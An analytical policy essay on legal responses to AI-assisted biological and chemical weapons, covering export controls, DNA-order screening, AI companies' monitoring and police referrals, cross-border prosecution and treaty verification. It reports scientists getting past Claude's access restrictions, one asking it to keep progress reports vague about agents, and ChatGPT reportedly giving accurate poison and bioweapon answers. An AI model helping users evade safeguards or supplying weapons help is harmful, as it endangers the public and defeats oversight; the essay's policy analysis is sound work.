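| Conduct | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Emailing an unlisted model's private weights abroad | Usually not, unless the sender knows of a weapons use or the recipient is restricted |
| Emailing listed DNA synthesiser software abroad | Often, depending on the destination |
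| Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download | Usually not |
| Knowingly advising a foreign weapons programme by video call | Yes, and the government would almost certainly refuse it |
| Letting foreign customers question a chatbot | Usually not, unless the company knows that it is supporting a weapons programme |

The law in the last row is the least settled. US officials have generally treated online access to software as a service rather than an export, because the customer never receives a copy. But an answer containing controlled technical data could be an export. As with complicity, much depends on what the company knows about the particular user, who may be one of millions.

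Export controls do little about open-weight models because they usually exempt published information. The exemption protects scientific exchange and, in the United States, free speech. It is also practical, since requiring a licence to send one foreigner a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. Oddly, though, a developer might need permission to send a listed tool to one laboratory abroad but not to publish it to the world.

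Governments have occasionally narrowed the exemption. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published influenza research in an American journal. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds. American rules also control some computer files for making guns even after somebody posts them online. A similar exception for models built specifically for weapons work would be defensible, but a general licence requirement for publishing capable models would burden far more legitimate research.

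A wilful violation of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, whereas American screening rules carry no criminal penalty. But export law does not cover a sale to a domestic customer who plans an attack within the country.

### Whether screening is worth the cost

Screening costs money and delays some legitimate research. If a supplier received 10,000 harmless orders and its software wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 100. Universities will also have to check where their scientists buy DNA. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who tested the chatbots, told *Science* that the November policy would create a great deal of work for biosafety officers. These burdens are tolerable if most orders go through automatically and suppliers do not have to verify known laboratories again for every order.

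A more serious objection is that a dangerous customer will go to a supplier that does not screen, and one such supplier is enough. The industry consortium says on its website that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, but a 2025 survey cited by the California Senate Committee on Health found that only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers confirmed that they screened. Both figures can be true if the large companies screen and many small ones do not.

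This is an argument for a law that covers the whole market. Careful companies now bear costs that their competitors avoid, and major American suppliers have endorsed such a law. Hopkins adds that foreign companies could decide to screen, even without a treaty, in order to sell in the American market. This would have less effect on a company that sells only at home. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to limit public information about the remaining companies so that an attacker can't identify a careless one.

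Gronvall's broader criticism is that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. She is right that screening cannot stop every route, but it applies even to people who use a chatbot without safeguards, and it costs far less than an epidemic. The case for making screening universal is strong even if the evidence on how much AI helps attackers remains mixed.

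### A crime of knowingly evading the checks

A universal screening law should punish ordinary failures with civil penalties, because a small company may misunderstand a technical standard or miss a dangerous sequence. Criminal liability should be limited to people who deceive a supplier to obtain a sequence they know to be restricted, and to managers who knowingly let such an order through.

American prosecutors may already be able to charge some dishonest customers with wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to obtain a transaction can be guilty of fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss. But a fraud charge addresses a biological danger only indirectly, and it does not clearly cover a manager who helps the customer without deceiving anyone. Other countries also define fraud differently.

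The main benefit of a specific offence would be earlier arrests. If a man invented a research institute to buy a restricted sequence, the police could arrest him before he had anything that counted as a weapon, and prosecutors would not have to prove that he planned an attack. The lie would be much better evidence of guilt than a question to a chatbot, since curious people rarely forge a laboratory's credentials. The extra penalty might deter a manager tempted by a profitable order, but probably not someone prepared to commit mass murder.

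The offence would need an exception for authorised testers, who use false identities to check whether suppliers are doing their job. It should also exclude scientists who make honest mistakes on forms. With those limits, it would add little risk for legitimate researchers, and prosecutors could reserve the weapons offences for cases where they can prove what the customer wanted the DNA for.

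## Detecting suspects and prosecuting across borders

A DNA supplier can report a suspicious order to the authorities, but an AI company may see the plan weeks earlier, while the suspect is still asking its model questions. Whether the police learn of the plan depends largely on the company.

### What AI companies monitor

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent users. Automated systems look for signs that someone is breaking OpenAI's rules, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations, because software can detect an alarming phrase but misinterpret what the user meant. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method and a date.

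That threshold suits a shooting better than a biological weapon. Someone growing a pathogen may be months from a usable weapon, so a credible plan could fail the test because the attack is not imminent.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that the company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how many conversations it had examined. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

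### Users who asked about biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such requests to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives had reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

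Much of this comes from unnamed insiders, and it does not establish how many of the users, if any, meant harm. But if a company bans someone and tells nobody, the police cannot check whether that person meant harm, and the user can move to another company's chatbot.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists got past the company's restrictions, including those on which countries can use Claude, and did research that could support biological weapons development. Some had state funding. One asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which biological agents were involved. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that the scientists intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

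Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". A police referral would achieve little against a scientist whose government is funding the work. If that work is for a weapon, the government is breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the information is more useful to other governments than to a prosecutor.

Anthropic also observes that openly hostile requests often come from unsophisticated users, while capable users ask questions that look legitimate. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch amateurs than people who could finish a weapon.

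### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest pressure for a legal duty to warn the police has come from a shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says that OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged conversations describing gun violence. The company contacted the police only after the shooting.

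O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Staff had considered a referral but had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. It had also discovered that the shooter had a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

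A referral in June might not have prevented a shooting the following February, but the police could have compared the referral with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. It would require AI companies to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*), though this would be weaker than a duty to do so. In September British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address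 AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

### Whether any law requires a report

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told reporters that each AI company sets its own policy on informing the police (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the weapons questions, which appears right for the United States. Federal law allows communications providers to disclose messages in a life-threatening emergency but does not require them to.

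European law is stricter. Under section 38B of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism must disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. The section could apply to an employee who read a user's plan for a terrorist attack and didn't report it, but not if the planned attack was private revenge.

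The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. "Hosting" means storing information for users, and it is unsettled whether that covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

### Designing a reporting duty

A legislature that wanted a clearer rule could borrow from two existing American duties, one covering child-abuse material and the other suspicious payments. The last column of the table outlines a possible duty for AI companies.

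| Feature | Child-abuse material | Suspicious payments at banks | Possible duty for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect, usually above $5,000 | A trained reviewer concludes that a user is probably seeking a mass-casualty weapon |
| Recipient | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | The Treasury's financial crime unit | One national office with weapons experts |
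| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | 30 days, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect | 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; otherwise a week |
| Immunity | Yes, except for misconduct such as malice | Yes, from civil claims | Yes, for reports made in good faith |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for knowing and wilful failures | Civil penalties; prison for wilful violations | Civil fines; prison only for deliberate concealment |

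What triggers a reporting duty matters most. Actual knowledge works as the trigger for child-abuse images because a reviewer can usually see that an image is illegal, whereas a conversation about toxins rarely breaks the law by itself. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, though several can concern the same user. That is far more than the roughly 200 police referrals in a quarter, partly because illegal images are much easier to identify.

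Applying the banks' lower threshold to AI companies would catch more plotters, but it would also encourage the companies to report almost everything. Banks already have this incentive, because they risk a penalty if they miss a suspicious payment and lose little by reporting an innocent one. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

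The recipient of a report also needs expertise that a local police officer would lack. OpenAI says that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) reviews child-safety reports before sending them to the police, and a national weapons office could review weapons reports in the same way.

American law requires companies to report child-abuse material they find but not to monitor their users for it, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forces a company to search private messages, the company may become the government's agent, and a court could exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as a government body or agent and held that it had carried out a search by opening a man's email. Congress could therefore more safely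 require AI companies to report what they find than require them to search, although a company that did not search would have nothing to report.

### False alarms and privacy

Even very accurate monitoring produces many false alarms when real plotters are rare. In a hypothetical case, ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are preparing a mass-casualty attack. The company's software flags nine of them, but it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent users, or about 10,000 people. Roughly one flag in 1,100 is therefore correct.

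Human review raises the share of referred users who are dangerous. If reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and mistakenly clear one plotter, the company refers 108 people to the police, eight of whom are plotters. Now suppose a new law makes the reviewers nervous, and they clear only 90% of the innocent users but none of the plotters. The police then receive 1,009 names, including all nine plotters and 900 more innocent people than before.

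A government might accept that trade-off for a weapon that could kill thousands, but only if the police have enough people to work through the list. They could start with discreet checks. A user who also appears in a DNA supplier's report of flagged orders would deserve far more attention than one who had only asked alarming questions.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) objects to compulsory reporting on privacy grounds. He argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same standard would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents. If the threshold were too low, innocent people could face police investigations "or worse". Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban in the Tumbler Ridge case. But he would first require companies to publish their thresholds and how many disclosures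 they make to the authorities each year. If the thresholds proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

His objection is very strong against a general duty to report suspicious behaviour, but weaker against a duty limited to mass-casualty weapons and to conversations a company's staff have already reviewed. The two ideas are also compatible, since published figures would show how many referrals came to nothing.

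### Models on private computers

No reporting duty will help if the suspect runs an open-weight model on his own computer, and fear of being reported may lead more people to do so. The police would then have to depend on older kinds of warning, such as a tip from a worried relative, a suspicious purchase or a rejected DNA order. If they seize the computer before the suspect erases or encrypts the files, they might find a fuller record of his conversations with the model than a company would have kept.

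### Turning a conversation into evidence

Users can delete conversations, and companies delete old data, so investigators must act quickly. In the United States, they can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they seek a court order. They normally need a warrant to obtain the conversations themselves. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Requests for content rose to 146 in the first half of 2026.

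The record should include the chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, according to a news report that Rijo cites. Without the answers, a court may be unable to tell whether a user asked for a plan or the chatbot produced one unprompted. Investigators should also record which version of the model was in use, because the same question may get a different answer a month later.

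A company's records identify an account, but prosecutors still have to prove who was using it. Families share computers, thieves steal passwords, and one intermediary in Anthropic's report was serving a dozen customers. Prosecutors can compare login times, internet addresses and devices with evidence of where the suspect was. Personal details in the conversation may also help, such as a complaint about a boss on the day the suspect was dismissed.

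AI agents make this harder because an agent asked to "find suppliers" may run dozens of searches that its user never sees. It would be unfair to treat each search as the user's own words. A useful log separates the user's instructions from the agent's steps.

Purpose is usually the hardest thing to prove, and selective quotation can badly mislead a jury. Three questions about poisoning a crowd look damning on their own but may look different among 300 questions about the plot of a novel. The defence therefore needs the whole conversation.

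### One plot in four countries

Suppose a man makes a toxin at home and plans to release it in a foreign city. He gets advice from a chatbot that runs on servers in a third country and belongs to a company in a fourth. Police search his home before he leaves.

The country where the man made the toxin has the strongest claim to prosecute him, because he acted on its territory. If he is also its citizen, it can rely on his nationality too.

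If a suspect abroad makes a toxin for an attack, the target country can claim territorial jurisdiction based on the harm he intended there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), an international court held that Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas killed people on a Turkish vessel. Although the toxin has not hurt anyone yet, some courts have accepted jurisdiction over foreign plots aimed at their territory. Many states also claim the power to punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten their security.

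The country where the servers are located could argue that part of the crime happened there. The connection is weak, since the company may move requests between data centres automatically and the man probably does not know where those centres are. The company's home country has authority over the company and its staff, and could prosecute an employee who knowingly helped, but it has little claim to jurisdiction over the man himself.

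If he had carried out the attack and killed foreign tourists, their countries might also have claimed jurisdiction based on the victims' nationality, as the United States can under its main biological weapons offence.

International law does not rank countries' competing claims to prosecute a suspect. In practice, the country holding the suspect usually decides whether to try or extradite them. Another country may still be able to try someone who has been acquitted, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans a second trial only within the same country, although many extradition treaties go further.

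### Getting the evidence and the suspect

The man's country decides to prosecute, but the company holding the conversations is abroad. The formal way to obtain them is mutual legal assistance. Prosecutors send a request to the company's country, where officials check it and ask a judge to order disclosure. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

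Some countries have faster arrangements. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data before a full request arrives, and since 2022 British investigators have been able to send some orders directly to American companies. American law requires providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad, so the location of the servers often matters less. Companies can also volunteer information, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case when it alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

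The case can fail altogether if the man's country never made it a crime to develop a toxin weapon. Its prosecutors would need another charge, such as attempted murder, and he may not have gone far enough for that. The target's country could ask for his extradition, but the missing offence would usually block that too. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The biological and chemical weapons treaties contain no duty to extradite or prosecute, so he might go free.

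If the gap were instead in the company's country, the man would face trial, but that country might refuse to seize the conversations because his conduct was not a crime there.

The possible sentence can also hinder cooperation between states. In *Elgizouli v. Home Secretary* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Britain had acted unlawfully by giving the United States evidence about a suspected Islamic State member without an assurance that he would not face the death penalty. American law also allows the death penalty for fatal chemical attacks.

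### Why the International Criminal Court does not fill the gap

Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, the International Criminal Court can try individuals only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Making or possessing a biological or chemical weapon is not among these crimes.

In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court added the use of biological weapons to the list of war crimes. The amendment borrows the Biological Weapons Convention's broad wording on agents and toxins, so it would cover a pathogen designed with AI. But it bans only "employing" them, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, so someone who releases a virus in a peaceful city has not committed one. The amendment also applies only to members that ratify it, and most have not.

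A peacetime attack might count as a crime against humanity if it were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthered the policy of a state or organisation. A terrorist group could meet that test, but someone working alone with a chatbot could not. Genocide is the only crime that might cover a lone attacker. It requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and the court's rules cover conduct that "could itself effect such destruction". Very few acts by one person could do that, but releasing a sufficiently dangerous pathogen might.

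The court also has no power over companies. The crime must normally be committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizen, unless the Security Council refers the situation to the court. The United States, China, Russia and India are not members. Even when the court has jurisdiction, it acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute properly. It would therefore probably not take over the case of the man with the toxin, however badly the four countries involved in that case handled it.

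### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

In 1998 the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group led by the biologist Matthew Meselson and the chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, published a draft treaty meant to close this gap. The treaty would make it an international crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon, or to assist anyone who does. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite or prosecute him, whatever his nationality and wherever he had acted. Holding public office would be no defence. Governments have never adopted the draft.

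The draft would help most in the example above. Every state party would need a matching offence, and the man could not escape prosecution by moving from one to another. The draft's ban on assistance would also apply to an AI company employee who knowingly helped him. States have already accepted similar rules for hijacking, torture and nuclear terrorism.

Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit these weapons, but it leaves the extradition problem unsolved. A new treaty would take years and would bind only the countries that joined, perhaps not those where suspects hide. Sceptics can therefore argue that governments should enforce the resolution before negotiating anything new, and the treaty's limits are a good reason to keep working on national laws.

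A better objection is that prosecutions could be political. Belgium cut back its broad law on international crimes in 2003 after complainants used it against foreign leaders. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, a virologist with a government grant might be arrested at a conference abroad if a prosecutor there did not believe his research was peaceful. As with the scientists in Anthropic's report, it can be hard to judge whether research is peaceful.

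A revived treaty could reduce the risk by requiring a senior prosecutor's approval and clear evidence of a hostile purpose. Governments might also agree more easily on a version limited to non-state actors, though this would give up the draft's attempt to hold officials responsible. The draft was not written with chatbots in mind, so a new text should also require parties to preserve digital records within days of a request. The power to try a suspect may be of little use to a state if the company has deleted his conversations before the state's request for them arrives.

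## How states are held to their obligations

Someone needs to check national laws before a case arises, because other governments may otherwise not learn that a country never outlawed toxin weapons until they ask it to hand over a suspect. The chemical weapons figures in the table come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which covers the year to 31 July 2025. The latest full review by the Security Council's 1540 Committee dates from 2022.

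| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The OPCW, which has inspectors | Other members, helped by an office of four staff | A committee of Security Council members |
| States that report | 136 of 193 answered the 2025 questionnaire | Somewhat more than half in a typical recent year | 185 of 193 had reported at least once by 2022 |
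| States with laws | 166 report a law | No official count | Recorded country by country |
| Laws with penalties | At least 130 | No official count | Recorded separately for each type of weapon, with no pass mark |

### Checks on chemical weapons

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants that governments have declared and compare what they find with the declarations. In August and September 2025, Britain sent its plans for 2026, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country at short notice, but no member is known to have done so.

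Inspections can catch a factory that diverts chemicals but will not find someone making a weapon at home with a chatbot's help, so the OPCW also asks its members each year what laws they have. A complete law contains seven "initial measures", including the ban, penalties, and application to the state's own nationals abroad. The number of states with a complete law rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, with only two added in the last year. Another 36 states have only some of the measures, and 27 have no law or have not told the OPCW about one. Of those 27, 25 have reported a draft, but only nine answered the latest questionnaire. In these 63 states, about a third of the membership, a prosecutor might find that an essential provision is missing.

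The figures depend on governments' own reports. When a state does not reply, the OPCW generally keeps its previous entry. Some governments reported weaker laws than they had reported the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Several admitted that they had no full overview of their own legislation.

National laws also go out of date. In 2019 the members added new families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that only 82 of the 193 states had updated their rules to match. A chemical missing from a national list is still illegal as a weapon wherever the law follows the general-purpose criterion, but a licensing official may not know to ask about it. If AI makes it easier to design unlisted chemicals, officials will face this problem more often.

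### Checks on biological weapons

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. Topics now include high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and national laws. The treaty does not require the declarations, and nobody verifies them. On the legislation form, states mainly report whether they have laws on certain subjects, so a government can answer "yes" even if its statute is very weak. The four-person Implementation Support Unit collects the forms but has no authority to judge them. VERTIC and the UN's disarmament research institute run a useful public database of national measures, but they cannot compel anyone to contribute.

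A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. Russia did so in 2022 over its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the meeting ended without agreement. Article VI allows a member to complain to the Security Council. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry, but only China voted with it in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

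Russia's proposal failed for lack of votes, so the veto made no difference. But each of the three countries that opposed it could have vetoed it, however strong the evidence. The complaints procedure is therefore almost useless against a permanent member of the Council.

### Checks under Resolution 1540

The 1540 Committee consists of the Security Council's 15 members, supported by a small group of experts. It uses national reports and other official information to fill in a "matrix" for each country, a grid that records which activities the country prohibits and what penalties apply. The Committee says the matrices are meant to aid implementation, not to measure compliance. It cannot impose sanctions, and a state counts as having reported even if its only report is many years old.

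The Committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, is due to complete a full review by December 2027. That review would be a convenient time to start recording whether national laws cover computer-based weapon design and whether control lists include dangerous design tools.

### Why a law on paper is not enough

None of these systems can show whether a state enforces its laws. A country may copy a model statute and still have no laboratory that can identify a seized toxin, or no police officer who knows how to preserve a chatbot conversation. Even the number of prosecutions is hard to interpret, because a country with none may have no weapon-makers or may never have investigated.

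Better evidence would include how many licences officials refuse, how many sites they inspect and whether police and prosecutors have practised a case together. A government could also test its own system by sending a DNA supplier a suspicious order under a false name and checking whether the supplier's report reaches the right office. These tests would reveal more than another questionnaire, but none of the three systems requires them.

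### The BWC Working Group

The BWC's members have tried before to add a way of verifying compliance. Negotiations on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Twenty years later the United States proposed a working group on further measures, including some that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events, a British project that reports on the treaty's meetings. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up the present Working Group and assigned it seven subjects, among them verification, national laws, science and international cooperation. The group was to consider "possible legally-binding measures" and finish, preferably, by the end of 2025.

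Supporters of binding verification, including Russia and many developing countries, argue that only a treaty can give inspectors a right of entry and impose the same duties on everyone. The United States has long doubted that inspections could reliably detect a biological weapons programme, since even a small laboratory can do significant weapons work and much of its equipment has ordinary uses. A binding agreement would also need ratification, which could take years. Optional measures could begin sooner, but states hiding a weapons programme would be the least likely to take part.

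The October 2025 draft report of the BWC Working Group put off this choice. It proposed another group, open to all members, to work out verification measures and report by the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. That group would consider mandatory declarations, site visits, ways to investigate allegations and perhaps a permanent organisation. At the August 2026 session, a Dutch-led compromise defined part of the group's agenda in the language of Article I, covering prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment (United Nations transcript). The 2025 draft was much weaker on national laws, only encouraging states to "strengthen, review, and update" their legislation.

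The proposal for a scientific advisory body has made better progress. Its experts would serve as individuals, declare conflicts of interest and work in temporary groups on particular subjects. A review group would report to the members every year. The advisory body could be the most useful part of the package for AI, because an expert warning about certain models would help settle which measures are "necessary" under the BWC.

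The Working Group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the report. The group failed to agree on a final text in December 2025, and a further session in February 2026 made only modest progress (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)). At one point Russia called the discussion a "first reading", a description that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected (CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026)).

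The August 2026 session improved after a poor start. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that on the first day several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. That figure is encouraging but somewhat misleading, because no state is bound by any paragraph until all states accept the whole report, and the remaining text contains the hardest disputes. For example, the United Nations transcript of the last day records a disagreement over a draft provision that a cooperation group "should" report on its work. The United States wanted "may", and Iran wanted something stronger than "should".

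The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). If they reach consensus, the Tenth Review Conference can consider the report in 2027. It is unclear what would replace the process if they do not. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to discuss other forums. One possibility is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their development.

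### Using AI to verify the treaty

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Little seems to have come of the proposal in Geneva. It does not appear in CBW Events' reports on the August 2026 session, where American delegates raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the verification text. Under the 2025 draft report, a future verification group could study new technology, which could include AI.

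AI could still be useful for verification. Four officials cannot read every declaration, scientific paper and tender for laboratory equipment, but software could search them for inconsistencies. It might detect that an institute had declared no work on a pathogen while its staff were publishing papers on it, or that a supposed vaccine plant had never sold a vaccine. An analyst could then ask the government for an explanation. Such a system could start with public information and would not need a new treaty.

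An AI system would be much less reliable for judging whether a state has broken its obligations. Investigators have confirmed very few secret biological weapons programmes, so developers would have little data to train a detector on. As with monitoring chatbot users, even a small error rate would cast suspicion on many innocent institutions. A careful government could also keep its weapons work out of publications and public purchasing records, and feed the system false data.

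In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, technology policy analyst James Lewis (2026) uses a 1998 case to show what can go wrong when governments rely on remote evidence. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on the basis of satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American allegation concerned a chemical used to make nerve agent. A government could similarly misuse AI by presenting a political accusation as a neutral computer result. The AI system's operator could also learn other countries' commercial secrets or use the data to map the world's most dangerous research.

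These risks are manageable if the software only suggests questions and people decide what to do with the answers. Members should be able to examine the sources behind an alert and challenge it, and no single country should control the model. Even then, AI would make inspectors more efficient but would not replace them, because someone has to enter the building and see what is there.

### Helping states that cannot comply alone

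Some governments lack the people to write these laws, though they have no objection to them. The OPCW reviews draft legislation on request, runs forums where officials look for gaps in their laws, and pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones. In the year to July 2025, it discussed five new partnerships involving ten countries. It also invited four senior decision-makers from one state to learn why their draft law mattered and how to get it adopted. The 1540 Committee passes requests for help to states and organisations that have offered it, but has no large budget of its own.

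The BWC has much less to offer. The 2025 draft would have enlarged its support unit from four staff to seven and created a network of laboratories for training and expert advice. A planned trust fund would pay for projects, but the August talks stalled over who could contribute. The Netherlands wanted to allow donors such as the European Union, which is not a state, and suggested it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. The United States objected to allowing donors that were not parties to the treaty.

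Small delegations also struggle to take part in the negotiations. Thirty-three sponsored experts from developing countries attended in August, but some delegations had only one person to cover several simultaneous meetings. Their limited participation also affects the quality of the scientific advice. Uganda's delegate argued that a country with frequent disease outbreaks should have a voice in a body that discusses them.

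A country with no major AI company can meet its most urgent duties without copying the EU's AI Act. It needs a criminal offence that covers computer-based design, customs officers who can recognise controlled items, police who know how to request digital evidence from abroad, and access to a laboratory, perhaps one shared with its neighbours. Countries with AI testing institutes could help by sharing warnings about dangerous models, since few governments can afford to run the tests themselves.

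### When the state itself makes the weapon

Legal training and better forms cannot stop a government that breaks the treaty deliberately. The Soviet Union helped to create the BWC and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States has assessed in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny. A state laboratory with its own AI model would avoid most of the checks that might catch a private weapon-maker, because no company would monitor its conversations with the model and the police would answer to the same government.

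A state's own prosecutors are unlikely to charge scientists for following official orders, and immunity can prevent foreign prosecutors from charging senior officials. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal prosecution in other countries' courts, and the same protection covers heads of state and government. After leaving office, they generally keep immunity for official acts, although many lawyers and some courts make an exception for the most serious international crimes. It is uncertain whether that exception would cover secretly developing a biological weapon that nobody had used.

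The French case against Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad, shows that a warrant's validity can depend on whether a leader is still in office when it is issued. French judges issued a warrant for Assad in 2023 over chemical attacks that killed hundreds of people. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled it because he had still been president at that point, but allowed for a new warrant now that he had lost power, and judges then issued one. He had fled to Russia, so the new warrant may never lead to a trial.

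Syria also shows how governments can respond when a veto blocks the Security Council. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN–OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The following year the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Its investigators have since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW began working with the new authorities, and in July 2026 its Executive Council adopted a decision, co-sponsored by 66 states, on restoring Syria's rights (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)).

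The BWC has no comparable team. The nearest substitute is the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at any member state's request. The General Assembly endorsed this arrangement in 1987 and the Security Council in 1988, so he does not need the Council's permission each time. He has no permanent inspectors, so he relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. His team needs access to the site, and its task is normally to establish whether someone used a weapon, not who did. The team that confirmed the use of sarin in Syria in 2013, for example, had no mandate to assign blame.

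The mechanism's most important limit is that it covers the use of weapons, not their development. If a government were using AI to design a pathogen, the Secretary-General could not open this kind of investigation until someone alleged an attack. Before then, other states would depend on intelligence, defectors and perhaps information from AI companies, such as Anthropic's reports on state-funded scientists who got past its restrictions.

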